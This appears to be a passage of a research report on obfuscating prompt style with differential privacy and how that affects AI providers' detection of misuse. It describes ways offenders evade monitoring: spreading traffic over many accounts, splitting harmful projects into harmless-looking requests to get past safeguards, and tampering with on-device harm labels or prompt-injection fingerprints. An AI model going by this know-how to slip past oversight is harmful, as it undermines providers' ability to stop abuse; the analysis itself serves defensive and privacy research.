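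This result doesn't contradict the poor performance of StyleRemix and the scrubber. The bloggers' score is the share of individual texts the attacker gets right, while Pham and colleagues count an attack on a person as successful once it links one of their conversations, so a rewriter can protect most of a person's texts and still fail to protect the person.

### The subject as a link

Metric differential privacy is meant to keep the subject of a text recognisable, so texts can still be linked by subject. Even ideal noise hides someone only among people who write about similar things, and across all the prompts in an account that group can become very small. Suppose one user in 50 asks about marathon training, one in 100 about a thyroid condition and one in 200 about restoring old radios. If these interests are unrelated, only one user in a million has all three.

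A whistleblower who moves to a proxy and hides their style therefore gains less than they might expect. If they asked about the same factory and invoices from a named account last month, the provider can compare the subjects of the two sets of conversations. They would do better to keep those conversations apart from the beginning, or to leave out details that the model doesn't need.

Hiding style hurts the provider's ability to detect misuse less than it might seem, because a banned user who opens a new account to continue the same project still writes about the same subject. A rewriter that removed the subject would also make the chatbot's answers useless.

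Style matters more when a user returns with a different topic. Wang, Liu and colleagues report in *The Chatbot Knows It's You* that they can link a person's ChatGPT sessions without a login even when the topic changes sharply, so topic can't be the only thing that identifies people. Effective style hiding would protect a whistleblower most in these cases, but it would also most hinder a provider looking for a banned user.

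## What misuse detection relies on, and what it loses when style is hidden

How much of its ability to detect misuse a provider would lose if users hid their style depends on whether it uses style as evidence. AI companies don't publish their detection systems, but some publish accounts of users they have banned and explain how they detected them. Most of the evidence in these accounts is unrelated to writing style.

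### What gave the accounts away

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. It discusses detection methods most clearly in relation to illicit distillation, or covertly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival model. Companies that do this generally reach Claude through resellers, who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards.

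Anthropic uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to find the resellers' accounts. It tries to trace a set of accounts to one organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It has also built classifiers, programs that sort requests into types, to recognise attempts to extract the model's capabilities. If an account shows signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country, the company can ask the user to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail to.

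The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to people affiliated with Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. Every request contained the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. One pool of almost 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to another.

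Detecting an account that sends the same instruction 850 times a day doesn't require stylometry. Style would also be a poor guide here, because a program assembled the requests and some of the accounts carried traffic from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

High volume is harder to notice when an operation spreads its requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In such a case, coordination between accounts is better evidence than volume. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that the accounts in DeepSeek's part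 of the campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns.

Some of the political operations in Anthropic's September report more closely resemble the case of an individual who returns after a ban. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce invented news in favour of a political party. Their software always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic expected them to come back, so it built detections around what it calls the operation's "behavioral signatures". Anthropic doesn't define the term, but fixed batch sizes could be one such signature.

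A similar operation in Kenya asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. Anthropic found it after OpenAI passed on a tip about banned users who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

People also give themselves away in what they say. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from) and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions workers in a Cambodian scam network who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

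Many requests are less revealing, since translating a text or fixing code can serve a crime or an ordinary job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges. In one group of accounts working in Korean, many were active in the same narrow periods, and each had its own technical speciality. In another case, the email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A Russian-speaking malware developer used a small number of accounts to work on the same code across several conversations.

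OpenAI also describes the return of a Russian influence operation it calls "Stop News", which it had exposed in October 2024. The company later banned a new set of accounts that was producing material for the same fake news sites. The group was now making far fewer images and more scripts for short videos. OpenAI describes continuity in the group's websites and purpose, but not in its writing style.

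Finally, a provider has a copy of everything its model writes and can look for that text elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces an example of tweets from six X accounts that matched comments generated by a single ChatGPT account. Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that was identical to text from Claude. Such a match links an account to its user's public activity, even if the user has carefully disguised the account.

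### Does anyone link accounts by style?

Neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes linking accounts by an individual's writing style, and none of the other cases above depends on it. A few passages come close to describing it.

In one case, the users of several ChatGPT accounts claimed to work for a consulting firm in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the usual script in mainland China, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional characters. They were also mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. The script is evidence from their writing, but it only narrows the possible users to the population of a very large country.

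Vocabulary can further narrow down who the users are. Another group kept asking about protests, petitioners and police incidents in terms that suggested a connection to China's public security system, though OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they worked for. Anthropic lists a "state-security lexicon" and recurring document templates among the indicators of a Chinese operation that monitored religious leaders. Such clues point to an employer or a profession, and colleagues who use the same templates would share them.

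AI News lists "behavioural fingerprinting" among the defences that Anthropic recommends against distillation. The term refers here to patterns in the traffic between a customer's software and the model, though it also sounds like stylometry.

It is plausible that providers use style to link accounts, but they haven't documented it. They have the text, and the experiments on real prompts show that linking works for some users. They also have a reason to keep quiet, since offenders adapt to signals they know about. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, OpenAI found a scam network telling ChatGPT to leave them out. Threat reports also focus on spies, propagandists and organised fraud, where several people may share an account. A lone banned user who comes back would rarely be interesting enough to include.

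Anthropic doesn't discuss how Google or Microsoft link accounts, though it refers to a Google tracker of distillation attacks and a Microsoft report on malware spread through hotel WiFi.

Style could be especially useful when somebody steals an account. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker's requests were mixed with the owners' requests, so the account and payment details pointed to the victims. The problem is growing. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of still-valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in. He warns that crimes committed through stolen AI access are far harder for investigators to trace.

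In such a case, a sudden change in an account's writing style might reveal an intruder. This check would protect the owner, and it would only need to compare the account's new prompts with its earlier ones. Neither Anthropic nor Kirk describes anyone doing this, and it would be harder if the owner ran every prompt through a noisy rewriter.

### Putting harmless requests together

Besides identifying banned users, a provider might link conversations to detect misuse that single prompts don't reveal. Before someone detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, they asked ChatGPT about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things. Hunters and people planning a party ask the same questions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain why checking one prompt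 at a time isn't enough.

Anthropic's September report gives several examples. A Russian buyer of military goods asked for price quotes and tender documents in requests that seemed "individually mundane". A team in Yemen split its work on guided weapons across many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks.

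Brown and colleagues propose a *stateful* defence, which keeps a record of each user's past queries and the model's responses. It assesses this record as a whole instead of the latest query alone. If the record points to misuse, the defence blocks that user without affecting others. Their tests suggest that keeping such records is a promising way to catch harmful projects that users have split into innocent-looking pieces.

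Keeping a user's requests together makes misuse easier to detect. Suppose that one user in a million has a certain harmful project, and that such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to send each of the requests observed. A single request raises the odds of a harmful project only to about two in a million. But if the requests are independent pieces of evidence, twenty of them multiply to a factor of about a million, which makes the odds about even. If the user spreads the same twenty requests evenly over five accounts, each account has only four, which multiply to a factor of 16.

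The numbers are invented, and evidence from real requests overlaps, so it would accumulate more slowly. The same multiplication also reduces a user's privacy when they send many noisy prompts. Monitoring across conversations and recognising a writer both combine weak evidence, and both fail if the provider can't tell which conversations belong together.

For most users, the account is enough to link prompts from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume a stable account or other identifier, but acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts. Many people can also share one account. Anthropic investigated one that had been used to help write a grant application for research on poxviruses, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A record for that account would have mixed one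 customer's virology requests with everyone else's, and a ban would have affected all of them.

An anonymising proxy has a lawful purpose but creates the same difficulty. The provider could try to group the proxy's conversations by writer, using subject and style, but when Pham and colleagues did this with real prompts, the groups contained many errors. A stateful defence built on those groups would sometimes miss part of a harmful project and sometimes mistake the combined questions of several innocent people for one.

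The defence also requires someone to store the text. One platform serving virologists, some at military institutes, accessed Claude through a service with zero data retention, meaning the conversations aren't stored. Anthropic's classifier still blocked a request there for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, because it could assess that request without seeing any others. If a user had instead sent a series of requests that were each harmless alone, there would have been no stored text with which to connect them afterwards.

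### What noise removes and what it leaves

Metric noise changes only the words of a prompt, so most of these signals remain. The table assumes that the noise is weak enough to keep the topic recognisable, that it is applied to every word, and that the user has an ordinary account.

| Signal | Does it survive metric noise? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | In part | Noise changes word choice, and the word-list version also drops punctuation and word order, but attackers still recognised some fan fiction authors |
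| Topic | Yes | The guarantee is designed to leave texts with distant meanings distinguishable |
| Exact repeated text | Not as an exact match | Fresh noise produces a different version each time, though many versions together reveal the original |
| Code and names | Only if the program leaves them alone | Noise replaces them like other words, which usually makes code useless |
| Volume and timing | Yes | They aren't part of the text |
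| Payment and network data | Yes | They aren't part of the text either, but an anonymising proxy removes them |
| The model's own answers | Yes | The provider has an exact copy of what its model wrote |

Noise makes repeated text harder to detect but doesn't hide it completely. Suppose the noise leaves each word of a ten-word instruction unchanged half the time and keeps the words in order. The whole instruction would then arrive intact only about once in 1,000 requests, so a search for identical text would find very little. But a provider that lined up a few hundred versions could recover the original by taking the most common word in each position. An account that sent the instruction 850 times a day would supply enough versions within a day. The noise would also make the instruction less useful to its sender, because the model would often receive a garbled version.

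If the user's software saves the noisy version of a prompt and resends it for the same request, the provider sees an exact repetition, a signal that fresh noise would have disrupted. Resending also limits the loss of privacy. Repetitions within one account reveal nothing new about who its user is, but the same unusual string in two accounts would link them.

Code has to stay exact, so a privacy tool for programmers would probably leave it unchanged. The signal OpenAI noticed in the malware case, the same code in several conversations, would then remain intact.

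The prompt's language is also likely to remain, because a program that picks replacements from a Spanish vocabulary produces Spanish. This can matter a great deal in a small group. Pham and colleagues consider the rare non-English conversations in their data trivial to re-identify by language alone. Finer distinctions, such as Simplified versus Traditional characters, might disappear if the vocabulary contained both forms of each word close together, as with "colour" and "color".

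The model computes its answer from the noisy prompt, so by the post-processing property of differential privacy, the answer can't reveal more about the user's original wording than the noisy prompt already did. But to match an answer to a post on X, a provider needs only its own copy of the answer and the public post, and noise in the prompt changes neither.

Signals outside the text work well against crude mass registration but badly against someone who uses another person's account. Kirk describes a mass registration attack on an AI video company in which 251 IP addresses made over 105,000 attempts to sign up within a month, or about 420 each. Adding noise to the prompt doesn't change how well these signals work in either case.

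Noise would therefore be most helpful for escaping notice to someone who acts alone, sends few prompts, has changed every account detail, has moved on to a new subject and publishes nothing the model writes. None of the cases in the companies' reports closely fits this description, either because such people are rare or because providers don't catch them.

### A weak signal among a million accounts

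Even with style fully visible, a provider would struggle to use it to search all its accounts. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 of its 1,000,000 accounts belong to people it has banned before, and that its style comparison detects 10% of these returning offenders and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The comparison would find 100 offenders and flag 99,900 innocent accounts.

Only one flag in 1,000 is correct, which is also the share of offenders among all accounts. The provider would have done equally well by flagging a tenth of its accounts at random. The percentages resemble the result for ordinary users in WildChat, but the attack in that test had to identify the right account, which is much harder than raising a flag.

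Heavy users are easier to recognise, but this barely improves the search. At the rates for the programmers in SWE-Chat, the provider would find between 500 and 750 of the 1,000 offenders but still flag 99,900 innocent accounts, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Because innocent accounts far outnumber offenders, lowering the false positive rate helps more than improving detection. If Patel and colleagues' 17% detection rate and 1% false positive rate held for accounts, the provider would find 170 offenders and flag 9,990 innocent accounts. About one flag in 60 would be correct. To catch 100 offenders with half its flags correct, the provider could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,000. The tests on real prompts were too small, or their thresholds too loose, to show whether a detector can achieve this.

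The same weak comparison can be valuable to an investigator who already has other evidence. Suppose twenty new accounts share an unusual payment method with one banned account, and the banned user owns exactly one of the twenty. The investigator now needs to check only whether each new account resembles that banned account. In the search above, the wrong flags were spread over 1,000 banned accounts. If they were spread evenly, an innocent account would match this one only once in 10,000 comparisons.

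The chance of a correct match among the twenty accounts is 10%, and the expected number of wrong matches is 0.0019, so a match is right about 98% of the time. Nine times out of ten there will be no match, and the investigator will learn almost nothing.

That 98% holds only if the errors are spread evenly, and they may not be. If all twenty users write about the same subject as the banned user, wrong matches could be far more common. At 100 times the rate, a match would be right only about a third of the time. If the shared subject was also what drew attention to the twenty accounts, the investigator would be counting the same evidence twice.

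A link based on writing style could justify a closer look at an account, but a ban based on style alone would be hard to defend. Hiding style would deprive investigators of useful corroboration. It would affect style-based searches of the whole platform much less, because they hardly worked before.

### Who gains and who loses

Hiding style can also affect detectors that don't try to identify anyone. Soumik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Innocence in Styling*, studied the rewriting modes of consumer writing assistants, which are now built into products such as Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot. They tested open models trained for each detection task and GPT-4o without special training. The models were worse at inferring the writer's emotions from rewritten texts, which protects people from profiling, but they also made more errors in detecting misinformation.

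The study is only indirect evidence about prompts, because it concerns recognising emotions and false news stories rather than identifying people or requests for help with a crime, and because writing assistants don't add calibrated noise. But the result suggests that some content detectors rely partly on tone, so a provider might lose more than the ability to link accounts. A provider also can't treat smooth, impersonal prose as a sign that somebody is hiding, because millions of people can now easily rewrite their text, and most of those who do probably just want to sound better.

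Lawful users have good reasons to object to style comparison even if it works. To look for 1,000 returning offenders, the provider in the example would have to analyse the writing of 999,000 other people. The resulting profiles could connect a whistleblower's anonymous account to their named one. An employer in a lawsuit could try to obtain those profiles as well as the conversations.

A wrong link is also hard to dispute. Someone accused of using a stolen card can show a bank statement, but it isn't clear what would prove that two people merely write alike. People who share a first language, a profession or a popular prompt template would probably be at greater risk of being wrongly linked.

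Style can also be forged. Anthropic describes an operation, aligned with an Iranian opposition group, whose operators told Claude to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and chat with the activist's contacts. A program that identified authors by style might have attributed those messages to the activist.

Providers can argue for keeping writing style visible because a ban does little to stop a determined offender. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, the platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic detected this later activity but doesn't mention writing style as the reason. Still, a provider can't know in advance which signal the next offender will forget to change, so it has an interest in keeping as many signals as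 possible.

In biology, Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably tell a harmful project from a beneficial one when both need the same expert knowledge. It also argues that safe access will require signals about the account and its institution, as well as some stored data. Style is a poor substitute for this information because it can at best show that two texts have the same author, not that the author works at a reputable laboratory.

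Identity checks answer that question more directly, but they harm an anonymous user's privacy much more. A style comparison might have a 10% chance of matching a whistleblower, who would certainly lose their anonymity if the provider required a passport. If widespread style hiding led providers to demand identification from more people, some of the users it was meant to protect would be worse off.

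## Obfuscation designed to keep harmful requests recognisable

Suppose a banned user opens a new account and asks for help with a spreadsheet, and a stranger makes the same request in their own words. The provider can tell which prompt came from the banned user only by its writing style, which the noise hides. The bound on detectors applies to every program that examines the noisy text, including one that a provider runs for a good reason. So when detecting misuse depends on linking a prompt to its author, no change to the noise can preserve that link without giving up the privacy protection.

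Suppose both people ask for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Software can reveal this request without making the two prompts easier to tell apart, because both prompts contain it. The provider can then refuse without knowing who is asking. Revealing that a prompt uses *whilst* instead of *while* would make the prompts easier to tell apart if only one of the two people writes that way.

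### An infinite distance between categories

Distances based on word embeddings do not account for harm. "How do I remove a virus from a laptop?" and "How do I install a virus on a laptop?" differ in one important word, so the distance between them is small and the noise makes them hard to tell apart. A provider would want to know which question the user asked.

One solution is to change the distance. The user's software sorts each prompt into a harm category, such as "hacking", "weapons" or "none", and the distance becomes

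$$d_{\text{harm}}(x,x') = \begin{cases} d(x,x') & \text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ are in the same category} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The original definition by Chatzikokolakis and colleagues explicitly allows infinite distances. If two texts are infinitely far apart, the permitted factor is also infinite, so the guarantee does not constrain that pair. The new function still behaves like a distance because any path through another category is infinitely long.

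The software sends the category label unchanged and adds noise to the words as before. Two texts in the same category have the same label, so the label doesn't help anyone tell them apart, and the earlier guarantee for the words still holds.

*Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar "block-structured" design, with cities as the blocks. When the blocks are about equal in size, estimating how many people are at each place takes fewer reports than under ordinary local privacy, by a factor equal to the number of blocks. However, the design protects all pairs within a block equally. If a request for a phishing email and one for a program that steals passwords were both in a "hacking" category, they would have to produce nearly the same output. Making the protection within each category depend on the distance between prompts avoids this.

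Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also mention the opposite extreme, a distance of zero between different inputs, which means the program must treat them identically. For example, converting all text to lower case makes inputs that differ only in capitalisation identical. An ideal program would put texts that differ only in style at distance zero and texts that differ in harm infinitely far apart. But nobody knows how to remove every trace of style and nothing else, so noise would still have to hide most stylistic differences.

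### What the categories reveal

The label always reveals the category, even when the user has done nothing wrong. A whistleblower who asks how to report false invoices and somebody who wants to produce them might both get the label "fraud". A classifier on users' devices would also regularly label prompts from nurses who ask about overdoses and novelists who ask about poisons.

The labels reveal more as they accumulate. Suppose 30% of a professional security tester's prompts get the label "hacking", compared with 0.5% of an ordinary user's. If six of an account's twenty prompts have that label, that is about 340 million times as likely for the tester as for the ordinary user. This doesn't distinguish one tester from another, but two accounts with the same unusual mixture of categories, active at the same hours, could be easy to link.

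The guarantee makes a whole account harder to distinguish only from histories that have the same category at every position. If nobody else has the same sequence, the guarantee doesn't hide the account, even though it protects the wording of every prompt, and adding more noise to the words wouldn't change that. Using fewer categories would reduce the problem but tell the provider less. With a single "harmful" label, for example, the provider couldn't tell a request for a stolen password from one for a nerve agent.

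### Randomising the label

The software could hide individual labels by sometimes sending the wrong one. With two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", randomised response keeps the right one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

At ε = 3 this is 95.3%. The distance between categories is now finite rather than infinite, so the label alone can change the odds that a prompt is harmful by at most a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

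Even if a label is right 95.3% of the time, most flags can be false when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Among 10,000 prompts, the software would wrongly flag 4.7% of the 9,999 harmless ones, or about 474. It would also miss the harmful one 4.7% of the time, so there would be about 498 false flags for every correct one. These and the following figures for noisy labels are this report's own calculations, and they assume that the classifier itself never makes a mistake.

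A different way of randomising the label wouldn't improve this ratio. Acharya and colleagues show that the privacy guarantee is equivalent to a limit on the false alarms and misses of any detector. For the label, this means a harmful prompt can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. At $\varepsilon = 3$, with 9,999 harmless prompts for each harmful one, there must be at least 9,999/$e^3$ ≈ 498 false flags per correct flag.

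They also discuss a one-sided scheme, which suits cases where only one answer is sensitive. Applied to prompts, it would flag every harmful one and a random 5% of the harmless ones. No harmful prompt would be missed, but a flagged prompt would still probably be harmless, and the ratio remains 498 to 1.

Only a larger ε can make flags more accurate. For half of them to be correct, ε must be at least 9.2, at which point randomised response gets just one label in 10,000 wrong. But the share of correct flags is also the probability that a flagged user sent something harmful, and the noise was meant to keep that probability low.

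The label is more useful for recognising accounts that misuse the model repeatedly. At ε = 3, an account that sends 50 prompts, 20 of them harmful, would get about 20 flags, while an account that sends 50 harmless prompts would get two or three. A threshold of 15 flags would catch the first account almost every time and wrongly catch fewer than one harmless account in 100 million. Somebody who asks one alarming question out of curiosity could therefore plausibly deny having asked it, but a persistent offender couldn't.

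This works for the same reason that many noisy prompts reveal their author. But the security tester would also exceed the threshold, and offenders could stay below it by using a new account for every few prompts. Labelling each prompt also can't reveal a harmful project split into requests that are harmless on their own.

### Different noise for style and harm

A program could hide a prompt's style strongly and its harmfulness only weakly if it treated them as separate attributes and added noise to each separately. The general idea dates back to at least 2018, when *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* converted private algorithms for statistical databases so that the protection depended on a chosen distance between values. Liu, Oluwole and Qiu (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Perturbation*, went further and gave each attribute, or group of related attributes, its own ε and kind of noise.

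Applied to a prompt, their rule for combining these guarantees works as follows. Let $d_s$ be the distance between two prompts in style and $d_h$ their distance in harm. If the program adds independent noise to each, with parameters $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_h$, the exponents add up to $\varepsilon_s d_s + \varepsilon_h d_h$. If we measure the overall distance between prompts like the diagonal of a rectangle, a standard inequality gives

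$$\varepsilon_s d_s + \varepsilon_h d_h \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_s^2 + \varepsilon_h^2} \; \sqrt{d_s^2 + d_h^2}$$

So an overall ε of 5 allows 3 for style and 4 for harm, since 9 + 16 = 25, or 1 for style and about 4.9 for harm. The rule depends on how overall distance is defined. If it is the sum of the two distances, each attribute can have the full 5. If it is the larger of the two, the two epsilons must add up to no more than 5.

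None of these rules adds privacy. The exponent for two prompts that differ only in style is at most $\varepsilon_s d_s$, however the program treats harm, so hiding style well still requires a small $\varepsilon_s$.

DepHDP, a system by Liu and colleagues, first groups attributes that depend on each other. It then estimates how much adding noise to each group would affect the results the data collector needs. For groups with few possible values, it can calculate the best probabilities for replacing one value with another. For larger groups, or where the damage depends mainly on how far the replacement is from the original value, it uses standard noise that favours nearby values. Finally, it divides the overall ε among the groups to keep the total damage low.

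Liu and colleagues found that, at the same overall ε, DepHDP reduced the error by roughly 53–56% on census data, 14–19% on wine measurements and 48–67% on heart patients' records, compared with the strongest alternative they tried. All of these data were in tables. A table already has separate columns for attributes such as age and blood pressure, whereas a prompt does not come with style and harm separated. They neither propose nor test using the method on prompts.

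A prompt has no column for style, so software would have to extract its style and content, add noise to each, and write a new prompt from the noisy values alone. DepHDP also covers only a single release of data, while people send many prompts.

Combining a text distance with a harm label can also make the total ε very large. In *SoK*, a survey of metric privacy, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain how to combine two releases that use different distances. If the second distance is never more than *L* times the first, the total is $\varepsilon_1 + L\varepsilon_2$ under the first distance. But a harmful prompt can be very close to a harmless one, as with installing and removing a virus. If two such prompts are only 0.1 apart in the text distance and their labels are 1 apart, *L* is at least 10. A label with ε = 3 then adds at least 30 to the total. The closest pair of this kind determines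 the total for all prompts.

A distance designed to keep harmful requests recognisable might do better. Xie and colleagues suggest training text distances that separate texts with different sensitive attributes but keep harmless paraphrases close together, and harmfulness could be one such attribute. They list training these distances as an open problem, partly because the trained function must still satisfy the rules for a distance. Someone would also have to decide which requests count as harmful, and the guarantee would depend on that decision.

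### A noisy fingerprint beside the text

Software can send a short code, or fingerprint, that shows whether a prompt resembles a known attack, instead of putting the prompt into a category. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes such a system, developed at Microsoft. The company runs several AI services, but privacy rules prevent them from freely sharing users' prompts with each other, so an attack that one service has detected may go unnoticed in another for months.

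The attacks in question are prompt injections, a term that Gill and colleagues use broadly for text that makes a model follow malicious instructions or break its safety rules. When a service suspects one, BinaryShield makes a fingerprint in four steps:

1. **Redaction.** It replaces personal details with placeholders. In a request to move money, for example, the customer's name becomes [PERSON] and the account number becomes [ACCOUNT].
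2. **Embedding.** A neural network turns the redacted text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Sign bits.** Each positive number becomes a 1 and every other number becomes a 0.
4. **Random flips.** Each bit keeps its value with probability $e^{\alpha}/(e^{\alpha}+1)$ and otherwise flips. At α = 2, about 12% of bits flip.

The service sends the fingerprint to the others, along with technical details such as the region and the tools the model used. The other services fingerprint the prompts in their own logs the same way, look for close matches and report only how many they find. They compare two fingerprints by counting the positions where the bits differ (the Hamming distance).

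Gill and colleagues asked GPT-4o to paraphrase known attacks and tested whether the fingerprints still matched the originals. At α = 2 the F1 score was 0.94, against 0.77 for SimHash, an older method that fingerprints a text's wording. When only ten words had changed, both methods were nearly perfect. A commercial detector caught 78% of a sample of paraphrases and 80% of the originals, so paraphrasing didn't make the attacks harmless.

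In a larger test, the researchers hid the attacks among ordinary WildChat conversations in a log of 100,000 entries. BinaryShield ranked the right match first 79.2% of the time and in the top five 92.9% of the time. The original embeddings, which had no privacy protection, ranked it first 85.3% of the time. Searching was also 38 times faster with BinaryShield, because computers can compare bits very quickly.

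These results are good, but they don't show how many false alarms a service would get. In the test with the F1 scores, half of the pairs consisted of an attack and its variant, and the other half of two unrelated harmless prompts. The reported precision and recall imply that about 8% of the harmless pairs were wrongly counted as matches. At that rate, a search through 10,000 prompts containing one variant of an attack would return about 800 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce this number, and the ranking test suggests it could do so without missing most attacks. But every attack in that test had a match, whereas in practice a service often has to recognise that there is none.

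### Bit flips as metric privacy

BinaryShield's random flips are a form of metric differential privacy, with α as the epsilon and the Hamming distance between the unflipped fingerprints as the distance. To see this, take two prompts whose fingerprints differ in *k* bits before the random flips. Where the bits are the same, any given output is equally likely for both prompts. Where they differ, one prompt is at most $e^{\alpha}$ times as likely as the other to produce the output bit. The bits flip independently, so the factors multiply to at most

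$$e^{\alpha k}$$

In *Locality Sensitive Hashing with Extended Differential Privacy*, Fernandes, Kawamoto and Murakami (2020) prove this for fingerprints of any kind and show that a fingerprint without the random flips gives no such guarantee. In their toy example, one bit depends on which of two films a person has rated. Anyone who knows how the program calculated that bit learns part of the secret half of the time. SimHash, which Gill and colleagues call a privacy-preserving baseline, has the same problem because it has no random flips.

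The bit flips provide a guarantee, but it is very weak at useful settings. The table shows the F1 score on paraphrased attacks and the permitted factor for two prompts whose fingerprints differ in just 10 of 768 bits. The test used 768-bit fingerprints, and the factors were calculated for this report.

| α | Bits flipped | F1 score | Permitted factor at 10 bits apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.65 | 12 |
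| 1 | 27% | 0.80 | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.90 | 3.3 million |
| 2 | 12% | 0.94 | 485 million |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 | 11 trillion |

As with noise on words, a large factor doesn't prove that an attacker could succeed, but here a simple attack works. Someone might see a noisy fingerprint at α = 2 and know that it came from one of two prompts whose original fingerprints differ in 100 bits. If they choose the prompt whose original fingerprint matches the noisy one on more of those bits, they will be wrong less than once in a billion billion tries. So the noise doesn't stop a provider from testing whether a user sent a particular prompt.

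Reconstructing an unknown prompt from its fingerprint is harder, but Gill and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could do it. They don't recommend a value of α, leaving that choice to each organisation's privacy team.

The noise that protects individual bits has little effect on the total distance. Consider fingerprints of 1,024 bits at α = 2, a length chosen here as an example. When both fingerprints are noisy, the expected distance between them is

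$$D' = D + 2f(1-f)(1024 - 2D)$$

where *D* is the original distance and *f* = 0.119 is the probability that a bit flips. An original distance of 100 becomes about 273, and one of 500 becomes about 505. The results typically vary by about 13 bits, so the similar pair remains easy to distinguish from the unrelated one.

A shorter, noisier fingerprint would reveal less, but matches would be unreliable and the formal guarantee would still be too weak to protect most pairs of prompts. With 64 bits and α = 1, the largest possible exponent falls from 2,048 to 64, which is still very large. After the noise is added, two prompts whose fingerprints differed in a tenth of their bits are 26.5 bits apart on average, compared with 32 for unrelated prompts, with a typical variation of about 4.

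### Matching attacks and matching people

BinaryShield shares information between services that already have their users' prompts. Helping a provider that receives only obfuscated text would be a different application, in which the user's software would fingerprint the original prompt and send the fingerprint with the noisy version. The provider could then compare the fingerprint with those of known attacks.

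But the provider could also compare users' fingerprints with each other. The fingerprint is designed to stay similar when the wording changes, so it could undo much of the protection that rewriting provides. A whistleblower might ask about the same false invoices from a named account and later through an anonymising proxy. The two fingerprints may match even if the noisy texts don't, because redaction would remove the company's name but leave the subject.

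Nobody has measured how often this would happen. The harmless pairs in Gill and colleagues' test were deliberately unrelated, so the test never compared two prompts by one person about the same subject. There is reason to expect matches, though, because Fernandes and colleagues developed their hashing method to find people with similar interests, for example to recommend friends based on films they have rated or places they have visited. The method still found similar people considerably better than chance when about 5 of the 20 bits in each person's fingerprint were flipped.

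If the user's device sent a fingerprint only when a classifier on it suspected an attack, most prompts would not be exposed. People whose legitimate work often looks suspicious, such as the security tester, would still be exposed. The software could also switch to a new way of calculating fingerprints each day, so that the provider could only compare prompts from the same day. But repeated attacks on different days would no longer match either. The provider could recalculate the fingerprints of known attacks each day, since it has their text, but it couldn't do this for attacks it hadn't yet discovered.

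### When the user controls the software

A label or fingerprint is only useful if it accurately describes the prompt. In BinaryShield, the service makes the fingerprint, and the researchers assume that attackers can't tamper with the process. But an obfuscator has to run on the user's device, because otherwise the provider would see the original prompt. Someone who wants ransomware can therefore change the software to label every prompt "harmless", or to attach the fingerprint of a request for a recipe.

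Liu and colleagues note that malicious users can submit arbitrary reports to a system such as DepHDP. This may make the results less accurate, but it doesn't weaken the privacy of honest users. That is reassuring when collecting statistics but does little to help detect the malicious users.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that users can distort even statistics much more by faking their noisy reports than by lying about their data and then adding the noise honestly. For example, a provider estimating how many prompts are harmful has to correct for the random labels by magnifying small differences in the number of flags. At ε = 0.1, changing one report from "harmless" to "harmful" raises the estimated number of harmful prompts by 20. At ε = 3, it raises the estimate by only 1.1, so the noise adds little to the damage.

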